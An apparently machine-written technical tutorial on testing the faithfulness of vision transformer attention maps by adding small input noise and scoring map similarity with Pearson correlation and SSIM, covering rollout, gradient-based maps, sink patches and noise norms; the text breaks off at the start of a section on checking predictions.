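# Testing attention maps with small input noise: Pearson correlation, structural similarity and what the scores show about faithfulness

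## What the test does and why it is called a faithfulness test

A transformer is a neural network that splits its input into pieces called tokens and computes, at each layer, attention weights that set how much each token draws on every other. Researchers often overlay these weights on an image as a heat map and offer the map as an explanation, in which the bright regions are taken to show what the model relied on. A common check is to add a little random noise to the image, compute the map again and measure how similar the two maps are. The usual measures are Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and indicates how closely two maps follow a straight-line relation, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images window by window. Researchers often report high scores as evidence that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used to reach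 its output.

### From image to attention map

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which first cuts an image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels gives N = HW/P² patches of P by P pixels. At the usual training size of 224 by 224 pixels, 16-pixel patches form a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each color patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model turns these into a vector, adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, and puts one extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token to predict the image's class.

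The attention mechanism itself comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all tokens. This function, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights in a row add up to 1. For example, if a row has only three scaled matches, 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The value vectors of all the tokens are then mixed in these proportions for token *i*, so a weight is the share of a token's value vector that goes into the mix. The effect of that share on the final answer also depends on what the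 value vector contains and what later layers do with it.

To draw a map, one takes the class token's row of weights, drops the weight it gives to itself, arranges the remaining 196 in the 14 by 14 grid, and interpolates the grid to the size of the image. Wu, Kang and colleagues remark in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) that the results are visually convincing and agree with human intuition. The smallest standard model has 12 layers, each with 12 parallel attention computations (heads), so there are 144 such rows to choose from or combine.

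The idea that these weights explain something dates back to the introduction of the architecture. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might also make models more interpretable, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported that their model attends to regions relevant to the class.

### The five steps

1. Compute the attention map *M(x)* of the original image *x*.
2. Add a small random change *δ* to the pixels.
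3. Run the model on the noisy image and compute its map, *M(x + δ)*.
4. Score the pair of maps by Pearson correlation and by SSIM. Identical maps score 1 on both.
5. Repeat with fresh noise and with other images, and average.

For *T* images and *K* noise draws per image, with *S* standing for either score, the reported number is

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{TK} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k=1}^{K} S\big(M(x_t),\, M(x_t + \delta_{tk})\big)$$

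This formula only compares one map with another and does not include the model's prediction. A careful tester checks the prediction separately to discard pairs in which the noise changed the class.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is how correct the explanation looks to a person, whatever the model did. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

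Suppose a bank clerk rejects loan applications purely by ZIP code but tells every rejected applicant that their debts are too high for their income. This explanation is plausible because it sounds sensible, and stable because an applicant who resubmits the form with a salary one dollar higher hears the same reason again, but it is false. Suppose a second clerk decides by income before noon and by ZIP code after noon, and truthfully tells each applicant which one was used. If this clerk rejects two nearly identical applications, one submitted at 11:59 and the other at 12:01, the applicants hear different reasons, so the explanations are faithful but unstable.

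In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would believe it was the model's actual reasoning and act on it. They also describe an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgment of an explanation's quality, because anyone who could recognize the right explanation would already understand the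 model and would not need one.

Whether Pearson correlation and SSIM measure plausibility, faithfulness or stability depends on what they compare. *Vision Transformer attention alignment with human visual perception in aesthetic object evaluation* (2026) uses both to compare a transformer's attention with a map of where people looked, which measures plausibility. In a catalogue of explanation metrics kept by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, Pearson correlation is used to assess faithfulness by comparing importance scores with the change in the model's output when a tester alters parts of the input. Comparing the maps for an input with and without added noise measures stability. An early medical example is Douglas and Farahani's test on brain scans. They added slight noise, chosen so that the network's performance hardly changed, and compared the heat maps in luminance,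 contrast and structure, the components of SSIM. *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2023) classifies that work under stability and covers plausibility under a separate heading.

### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. They examined the tests researchers were using and concluded that each relied on one or more of three assumptions.

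The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter produced such cases for attention by training models that mimicked an original model's predictions but gave different explanations.

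The linearity assumption holds that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that the parts contribute independently. A heat map relies on something like this assumption because it gives each patch a single number regardless of its neighbors. The assumption also supports tests, such as deletion tests, that erase the highest-scoring parts and check whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the assumption has drawn justified criticism, and they decline to endorse it.

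The small-noise test is based on the prediction assumption, which holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The tester adds a small amount of noise to an image, so that the two inputs are similar, and can check that the model's outputs are similar too. If they are, the assumption implies that the model reasoned in a similar way both times. A faithful map reflects the model's reasoning, so the maps for the two images should also be similar. If they are not, either the map is unfaithful or the assumption is false for this model, which can reach similar outputs by different reasoning.

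That argument does not show that similar maps are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call the assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because a disproof needs only suitable counterexamples, while a proof would require a very large number of pairs, perhaps the entire input space. The assumption also implies that dissimilar decisions should receive dissimilar explanations. Noise that leaves the prediction unchanged never produces a pair of dissimilar decisions, so a method that returned the same map for every image would pass.

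The same paper argues that every explanation approximates the model and loses something, so every method will eventually fail a strict yes-or-no standard. It therefore recommends graded measures of how faithful a method is on a given task or kind of input. A score of 0.95 is graded, but it measures how similar two maps are, not how faithful they are to the model.

### How stability came to count as faithfulness

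Measurements of this sort are older than the three assumptions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that an explanation which is valid at a point should stay roughly constant nearby. They borrowed a notion from calculus, the local Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast a function's output can change relative to its input. With *Φ* for the explanation method and *ε* for the size of the neighborhood, their estimate is

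$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

This is a worst-case measure, because a search procedure looks for the nearby input that changes the explanation most, whereas the five-step test averages over random noise. The study tested seven explanation methods, none of them an attention map, and most did badly. Even Gaussian noise on images of handwritten digits changed the explanations considerably, in some cases dramatically, while the predicted probability barely moved. In one worst-case search on a photograph, the classifier gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after, yet the two heat maps looked remarkably different.

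Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no passing threshold for the Lipschitz estimate. They wrote that no single value is ideal, and they used the estimate only to compare methods with one another. They also asked whether an explanation should be robust when the model is not. If a classifier relies partly on background noise, someone debugging it probably wants the explanation to include the noisy pixels, even though they will differ from one input to the next. Another of their papers, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), lists faithfulness and stability as separate criteria. It tests faithfulness by removing features and checking whether the drop in the predicted probability matches the relevance scores, and it tests stability with the Lipschitz estimate.

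Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, gave the two ideas formal definitions side by side. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius *r* of the input:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\|$$

Infidelity brings in the model *f*. It takes a significant change *I* to the input, such as blanking out a square, and compares the change in output that the explanation implies with the change that actually occurs:

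$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower values are better for both max-sensitivity and infidelity, but an explanation can do well on the first and poorly on the second. For example, the model *f(x)* = 2*x*₁ ignores the second of its two inputs. One explanation always gives the two inputs the scores (2, 0), and another always gives them (0, 2). Because neither explanation changes, both have a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible. If both inputs equal 1, setting each to zero in turn lowers the output by 2 and 0. The first explanation's scores match these drops, so its infidelity is 0. The second explanation's scores are wrong by 2 each time, so its infidelity is 4.

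Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation minimizes sensitivity, and they call such an explanation trivial and vacuous. In their measurements on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the explanation with the lowest infidelity (0.04) also had the highest sensitivity (1.33), while the most stable one had a sensitivity of 0.41 and an infidelity of 0.15. The explanation with the lowest infidelity was designed to minimize that measure, which gave it an advantage. The two measures are still related. If an explanation is far more sensitive than the model itself, its infidelity must be large somewhere near the input, and moderate smoothing of an explanation often improved both scores. Severe instability can therefore be a warning that an explanation is unfaithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg's argument supports using it that way. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the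 Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) describes the two measures as complementary, with infidelity measuring accuracy and max-sensitivity measuring robustness.

In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues start from Jacovi and Goldberg's notion of faithfulness and state that it encompasses two properties, completeness and stability. An explanation is complete if it covers all the factors relevant to the prediction. Hu, Liu and colleagues say self-attention already has this property. If so, only stability remains to be secured, and a test of stability serves as a test of faithfulness.

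This is a large assumption, because researchers already disagreed about whether large attention weights mark what matters to a prediction. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) recounts that Jain and Wallace and also Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that large weights do not necessarily indicate high importance, and that Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can give faithful explanations in certain cases. Neither side held that attention is automatically complete, and Jacovi and Goldberg had warned, using attention as their example, that claims of built-in interpretability need testing. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), who broadly reproduced the experiments of Hu and colleagues, objected that the formal definition of a faithful vision transformer seems to emphasize only stability.

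The term "faithfulness" has no settled use. Wu and colleagues require the scores in a map to represent how much the corresponding pixels influence the prediction, and *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports no consensus on how best to measure faithfulness. Medical studies also differ over what a stability score shows. *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology* (2026) correlates heat maps before and after small changes in tissue staining, and interprets the high correlation as a sign that the model consistently locates core pathological structures. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (2026) computes a similar score but declines to treat it as evidence of lesion localization, diagnostic correctness or causal validity. It is therefore unclear what someone could conclude from an average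 correlation of 0.95 between the attention maps of a few hundred images before and after adding noise.

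## Choosing which attention map to test

Researchers build the map *M(x)* from a model's class-token rows in several ways, some of which also use gradients, and the choice has a large effect on the score. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) computed several maps from one vision transformer on the same photographs of Mexican buildings. They measured how fast each map changed with the input, using the Lipschitz ratio of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. The average ratio was 2.34 for attention rollout, 6.2 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for a map that multiplies gradients by relevance scores. The ratio also depends on the scale of a map's values, so these averages give only a rough comparison.

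### The last layer's attention

The simplest candidate is the class token's row in the last layer. Number the class token 0 and the patches 1 to *N*, and write *A*<sup>(ℓ,h)</sup> for the attention matrix of head *h* in layer *ℓ*. With *L* layers and *H* heads, the map of a single head and the average over heads are

$$M_h(j) = A^{(L,h)}_{0j}, \qquad \bar{M}(j) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(L,h)}_{0j}$$

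Some architectures, such as Swin and the Pyramid Vision Transformer, have no class token. For these two, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) averaged the rows of all tokens instead in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*. The resulting map shows how much attention each patch receives from the whole image, which is a different quantity from the class token's attention, although it goes by the same name.

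The softmax is the only source of smoothing in a single head's row, and averaging over heads adds more. If 12 heads responded to noise independently, their average would fluctuate about 3.5 (√12) times less than one head. The true reduction is smaller because all the heads receive the same noisy tokens. The average also mixes important heads with unimportant ones. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) argue in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* that a plain average distorts the map for this reason. Ayyar and colleagues add that heads with little variation produce flat maps, which dilute the stronger ones.

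Attention weights in the last layer are also hard to interpret, because by then each patch's vector contains information from many other patches. A large weight on patch 57 is a weight on that mixture, which may not consist mainly of what is visible in patch 57. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested attention weights in a six-layer language model that predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, recorded the effect on the prediction, and compared the effects with the class token's attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. In the examples they plotted, attention above the third layer was almost uniform.

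### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy was to trace attention back to the input. If the class token gives token *i* a weight of 0.3 in the second layer, and token *i* gave input *j* a weight of 0.5 in the first, then the path through *i* carries 0.15 of the class token's attention to *j*. Adding up all such paths is the same as multiplying the matrices. The method also allows for the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output so that each token keeps its earlier contents. It does this by averaging each attention matrix with the identity matrix *I*. With *Ā*<sup>(ℓ)</sup> for the average over heads, attention rollout is

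$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad M(j) = R_{0j}$$

In the verb task, the rank correlation with the blanking effects was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage was much smaller in a larger model that classified the sentiment of sentences, where the researchers compared the weights with input gradients. Both correlations were very low (0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout).

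Published versions of rollout differ. *GMAR* (2025) multiplies matrices of the form *A + I* without halving them. Over twelve layers, this makes every value 2¹², or 4,096, times larger but leaves the pattern unchanged. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) point out in *SkipPLUS* that some methods leave out the identity matrix. Leaving it out does change the pattern.

Rollout builds in far more smoothing than a single layer. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, analyzed it with the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures how much the rows of a matrix differ:

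$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k} \sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}|$$

The coefficient is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two of the rows have their weight on entirely different tokens. The researchers trained transformers of different depths to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. For the rollout matrix averaged over the test data, the coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, so it roughly halved with each added layer. Prediction accuracy hardly changed with depth.

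When the coefficient is this small, every token has almost the same row, so the class token's map contains almost nothing specific to that token. The late layers also have little influence on the map, because any change in the last layer's attention is multiplied by the product of all the earlier matrices, which shrinks it at least by the factor *κ* of that product. If the earlier layers have a coefficient of 0.00076 and noise moves a tenth of the last layer's class-token attention from one patch to another, the rollout map changes by at most 0.000076, summed over all patches. A test on this map would barely detect the change in the last layer.

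These measurements come from tabular data, and image models may contract less. Averaging matrices over a test set can also lower the coefficient. Contraction makes the rows of one input's matrix similar to each other, but does not by itself make the maps of two different inputs similar. Biccari and colleagues present rollout as a description of how attention spreads through the layers and decline to call it a faithful attribution.

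Rollout also doesn't depend on the predicted class. An image of a cat and a dog has the same rollout map whether the model predicts "cat" or "dog". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes this limitation but still uses rollout as a close readout of how the model routes information between tokens.

### Maps that use gradients

A gradient can bring the class into the map. The gradient of the class score *y<sub>c</sub>* with respect to an attention weight shows how much the score would change if that weight rose slightly. Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero, averages over heads and accumulates the result from the first layer to the last:

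$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}} \odot A^{(\ell,h)}\right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{(\ell)} R$$

The symbol ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication, the plus sign means that negative values are replaced with zero, and *R* starts as the identity matrix. The map is again the class token's row. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) introduced an earlier version that used relevance scores in place of the attention weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes these scores by passing the class score back through the network and dividing it among the inputs of each layer. This earlier version is the map that had a Lipschitz ratio of 13.5.

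Like rollout, the method smooths by averaging heads and combining layers. It also sets negative products to zero, which hides any change among them. But the gradients add another source of variation because they depend on every later layer and on the class score, so noise can change them even where the attention weights stay the same. A tester also needs to use the same class *c* for both images, because otherwise the two maps explain different outputs.

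Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is a method for convolutional networks, an older type of image model. It weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds the channels up. A transformer has no such layer. Chefer and colleagues therefore treated the heads of the last attention layer as channels, each holding the class token's row as a 14 by 14 grid:

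$$\alpha_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^{(L,h)}_{0j}}, \qquad M(j) = \left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_h A^{(L,h)}_{0j}\right)^{+}$$

The test did not use the model's final output because only the class token is passed from it to the classifier, so the gradients for all the patches are zero there.

This construction smooths by averaging 196 gradients into one number per head. If those 12 numbers hardly change, the map is a fixed mixture of 12 attention rows and is about as stable as they are. If all 12 are negative, the map is zero everywhere. Two such maps are identical, but their Pearson correlation is undefined because each map is constant.

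Maps from the same model can rank pixels differently. Chefer and colleagues masked pixels from highest score to lowest and measured the area under the accuracy curve, which is smaller when accuracy falls faster. The area was 17 for their 2020 method, 20 for rollout, 24 for the last layer's attention and 34 for Grad-CAM. A stability score for one of these maps therefore doesn't apply to the others.

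### How input noise reaches the map

Noise begins as changes to pixels. Each entry of a patch's vector is a weighted sum of the patch's 768 pixel values, and independent changes partly cancel in a sum. If the weights formed a plain average, the noise in that entry would be √768, or about 28, times smaller than the noise in a single pixel. What remains passes through the layers and alters the queries and keys, and with them the scaled matches *s<sub>j</sub>* = *q · k<sub>j</sub>* / √*d* that enter the softmax. The softmax then determines how far a shift in these matches moves the weights:

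$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = a_i(\delta_{ij} - a_j)$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the weight on token *i*, and *δ<sub>ij</sub>*, which has nothing to do with the noise *δ*, equals 1 if *i* and *j* are the same token and 0 otherwise. Adding up the effects of many small shifts gives

$$\Delta a_i \approx a_i\Big(\Delta s_i - \sum_j a_j\,\Delta s_j\Big)$$

A shift that is the same for all tokens therefore has no effect, and other shifts move a weight in proportion to its size.

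With only two patches, the weights depend solely on the difference between their matches. Suppose noise raises this difference by 0.2:

| Difference before noise | Difference after noise | Larger weight before | Larger weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 0.9975 | 0.9980 |

The disturbance is the same in both cases, but the weight changes roughly a hundred times less in the second. A head that places nearly all its weight on one token, as this one does, is saturated. It is stable because the softmax curve is nearly flat at that extreme, and it would be just as stable if the dominant patch showed empty sky.

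A head can also be stable because it gives every token nearly the same weight. If its query and key vectors are very short, their dot products are all near zero, and each of the 197 tokens receives a weight of about 1/197, or 0.0051. Noise changes the dot products of short vectors very little. Even if it raised one patch's dot product by 0.2, that patch's weight would only go from 0.0051 to 0.0062. The map is nearly flat before and after, so it scores well on any measure of absolute difference. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean first, so it depends on the faint pattern that remains.

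Larger disturbances can change what an attention map highlights. *Visual Attention Emerges from Recurrent Sparse Reconstruction* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2022) shows an image of an airplane in severe simulated snow, where the self-attention map highlights the snow and misses the airplane. A test with small noise does not cover such conditions.

### Sink patches

Many vision transformers give a few patches, called sink patches, a large share of the attention regardless of what those patches show. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, came across them when DINOv2, a model trained on unlabeled images, did poorly at locating objects through its features. Its attention maps had sharp peaks in odd places, and the tokens responsible had vectors about ten times as long as the rest. In the largest version of the model, these tokens made up 2.37% of all tokens,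 which would be about six patches in a 16 by 16 grid.

These tokens mostly lay in uniform background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbors. Darcet and colleagues tested what the tokens contained by training simple classifiers on them. The classifiers recovered a patch's position in the image 22.8% of the time from an outlier token and 41.7% of the time from a normal one. But the outlier tokens held more information about the image as a whole. Classifiers trained to identify aircraft models reached 79.1% accuracy from a single outlier token and 17.1% from a single normal one. The researchers concluded that the model learns to recognize patches with little useful information and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

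If that is right, a bright sink patch is misleading because it makes the model seem to have relied on the pixels underneath. The weight can still be a correct record of the computation, since the class token may well draw on that patch's token.

Sink patches also raise stability scores. Slight noise leaves a plain background plain, so the same patches are likely to be sinks before and after the noise is added. If one sink takes 60% of the attention on the patches and the other 195 patches share the rest, at about 0.002 each, that peak alone can bring the Pearson correlation close to 1. The model produces such peaks in many images, so they can raise the average for a whole dataset. In collections with a fixed layout, such as X-rays with black borders, the peaks may fall in the same places every time. Similarly, Chefer and colleagues observed that rollout on a language model mostly highlighted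 the separator token, a marker that is part of every input.

Darcet and colleagues proposed fixing this by adding extra tokens, called registers, to the input during training. The model can use them as storage and discards them at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible peaks, and accuracy on ImageNet was the same or better for most of the models they trained. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, did not have these peaks.

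Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, but Baxevanakis and colleagues later found them in small versions of other models. They also found that one version of DINOv2 had a dominant peak in its attention map at a patch without an unusually long vector. A tester should therefore look for sinks in the attention weights themselves, whatever the size of the model.

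Testers can now deal with sinks in an existing model. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds registers to a copy of the model and trains the copy to imitate the original. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create the long vectors. Either method lets a tester see how much of a high score came from sinks. However, each produces a modified model, so its maps explain that model rather than the one in use.

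### Scaling, enlargement and the order of averaging

A tester makes several more choices between computing the map and scoring it. One is whether to keep the raw weights or rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, which is called min–max scaling:

$$M'(j) = \frac{M(j) - \min M}{\max M - \min M}$$

Scaling a map to the range 0 to 1 makes every value depend on the largest one. Suppose a map's weights run from 0.002 to 0.020, and noise raises only the highest weight, to 0.022. A patch with a weight of 0.011 has a scaled value of 0.50 before the noise and 0.45 after it, although its attention did not change. The highest weight did change, but its scaled value is 1 both times. Pearson correlation is the same with or without this scaling, but SSIM is not.

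The tester must also choose the size at which to compare the maps. Enlarging a 14 by 14 grid to 224 by 224 pixels turns 196 values into 50,176 without adding any information, so a significance test that counted each pixel as a separate observation would greatly overstate the evidence. Mehri and colleagues use nearest-neighbor enlargement, which copies each value into a block of 256 pixels and leaves the Pearson correlation unchanged. Chefer and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which blends neighboring values. Away from the edges, blending reduces the variance of independent patch-to-patch fluctuations to 4/9 of its original value on average, while patterns that extend over many patches lose much less. Interpolation therefore tends to raise the correlation when noise changes individual patches but preserves the broad pattern.

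A tester who uses several heads can average them and score the result, or score each head and average the scores. The two can differ enormously. In this extreme example, noise makes two heads swap their weights on three patches:

| | Original | With noise | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | −0.21 |
| Head 2 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.21 |
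| Average of both | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 1.00 |

Both heads changed completely, but their average did not change. Either procedure is acceptable, since one tests the combined map and the other tests the individual heads. Reporting only the best of 144 heads is harder to defend, because readers can learn little about the other heads from the highest score.

### What to state about the map

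A stability score is hard to interpret or reproduce unless its author gives these details of the map:

- the model, its training, its patch size and whether it has registers
- the layers and heads, and whether the map uses the class token's row or an average over all tokens
- the full formula for any map that combines layers, including how it treats the residual connection
- for maps that use gradients, the class, and whether it was the same for both images
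- which tokens the author dropped, and whether the remaining weights were rescaled to add up to 1
- any min–max scaling, the size at which the maps were scored and the method of enlargement
- whether averaging over heads came before or after scoring
- the share of the map held by its largest patch, averaged over the images

One line of code can compute the largest share of attention that falls on any single patch. In a perfectly flat map of 196 patches, this share is about 0.5%, so a value near that suggests a flat map, while a value above 50% points to a saturated head or a sink patch.

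## Adding the noise and keeping the prediction fixed

Once the map's formula is settled, a tester still has to decide how much noise to add, how to draw it, and what to do when the model classifies the noisy image differently. These choices turn the five basic steps into a longer procedure:

1. Choose a norm (a way of measuring the size of a change), a radius *ε* and a noise distribution, and record the random seed.
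2. Run the model on the image *x*. Store the top class, the class probabilities and the map *M(x)*.
3. Draw noise *δ* whose norm is at most *ε*.
4. Add the noise and clip every value to the valid pixel range, which gives the noisy image *x′*.
5. Run the model on *x′*. If the top class is the same, the pair is prediction-preserving. Put all other pairs in a separate group.
6. Compute *M(x′)* with the same formula and score it against *M(x)*.
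7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for several draws, and the whole procedure for many images and several seeds.
8. Repeat everything at other radii.

Running the code once with a radius of zero is a quick check, because both scores should then be 1. If they aren't, something other than the noise is changing the map. One possible cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and should be inactive during a test.

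### Norms and radii

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1, one level on the usual scale of 0 to 255 is 1/255. Testers mostly use two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

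All images within a given distance of *x* form a ball around it. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains every image in which no value differs from the original by more than 8 levels. An ℓ2 ball limits only the total change, so it also contains images in which a few pixels change drastically. Turning 16 black pixels white changes 48 values by 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 norm of √48, or about 6.9. Uniform noise within ±8/255 has almost the same ℓ2 norm, because each value has a standard deviation of 8/255 divided by √3, or 0.0181, and multiplying this by √150,528 (about 388) gives 7.0. The noise looks like faint grain, while the changed pixels appear as scattered white dots. A radius therefore means little unless the tester also names the norm and the distribution.

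| Noise | Largest change to one value | Typical ℓ2 norm | Standard deviation of a patch's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform within ±8/255 | 8/255 | 7.0 | 0.00065 |
| Exactly +8/255 or −8/255 at random | 8/255 | 12.2 | 0.00113 |
| Gaussian, σ = 8/255 | no limit | 12.2 | 0.00113 |
| Gaussian, σ = 8/255, redrawn if outside ±8/255 | 8/255 | 6.6 | 0.00061 |

Plain Gaussian noise is unbounded. With σ = 8/255, about 48,000 of an image's 150,528 values change by more than 8 levels, and the largest change is typically around 36 levels. A tester who wants a bound has to truncate the distribution, for example by redrawing every value that falls outside the bound.

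Noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius 7 nearly always has a length of almost exactly 7, because in so many dimensions almost all of the ball's volume lies next to its surface. Half of the volume lies beyond 99.9995% of the radius.

Such noise often barely changes attention because independent changes partly cancel within a patch. Under the uniform noise, the average of a patch's 768 values shifts by about 0.00065, a sixth of one gray level, although first-layer weights that respond to fine texture let more noise through. If all 768 values increased by 8/255, as in a slight change in lighting, the average would shift by 0.031, or 48 times as much, and the image would still be in the same ℓ∞ ball. A map can therefore be very stable under pixel noise but less stable under a brightness change that is no larger in the ℓ∞ norm.

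Where the code adds the noise also matters. For most ImageNet models, the software first standardizes pixel values by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. Noise of 8/255 added after that step changes the original pixel values by less than 2 levels.

### Clipping, repeated draws and the radius sweep

Clipping keeps the noisy image valid. It can't push the image out of the ball, because the original values are valid and clipping only moves the noisy ones closer to them. But it changes the noise, because a pure white pixel can only get darker. Under uniform noise of ±8/255, half of the draws leave the pixel unchanged and the rest darken it, so it loses 2 levels on average. A whole white patch dims by about 0.0078, which is 12 times the standard deviation in the table. The black border of an X-ray brightens by the same amount. A tester should therefore measure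 the size of *x′ − x* after clipping and look separately at images with large black or white areas.

*Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* (2022) added Gaussian noise at many levels, with 250 images at each, and plotted the Lipschitz ratio. The ratio leveled off as the noise grew, so the distance between the maps kept increasing roughly in proportion to the noise. At the highest noise levels, from 175 to 200, clipping caused stronger saturation. Grad-CAM was less stable than two other methods, FEM and MLFEM, even at intermediate levels, where clipping matters less.

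Testing several radii is worth the extra computing time because almost any score is possible, depending on the radius chosen. As the radius shrinks, the score of any continuous map that isn't flat approaches 1. At a large enough radius, the noise hides most of the image. Radii of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels would show where the maps begin to change and whether the predictions change sooner. Each image should have one noise pattern, scaled to each radius, so that differences between the scores don't come from different random draws.

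Extra draws and extra images reduce different kinds of uncertainty. If scores vary between images with a standard deviation of *s<sub>b</sub>* and between draws on the same image with *s<sub>w</sub>*, the standard error of the average over *T* images with *K* draws each is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_b^2}{T} + \frac{s_w^2}{TK}}$$

With *s<sub>b</sub>* = 0.10, *s<sub>w</sub>* = 0.05 and 200 images, increasing the draws per image from one to ten lowers the error only from 0.0079 to 0.0072. Doubling the number of images instead, with one draw each, lowers it to 0.0056. More draws are more useful for finding an image's lowest score, which an average hides.

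Recording the seed lets others rebuild the same noise. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026), a study of brain scans from stroke patients, gave each slice its own random generator, which made it possible to recreate the exact noisy slices from the main evaluation when Grad-CAM maps were drawn for two examples. The scores beside those maps come from one seed, whereas the primary analysis uses three.

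### Checking the prediction

If noise changes a model's answer from "cat" to "dog", a faithful map may well change too, since it now has a different decision to explain. Averaging such pairs with the rest would lower the score of a map that did its job. It would also raise the score of a map that stayed the same when it should have changed. This is why step 5 separates them. The usual filter compares only the top class:

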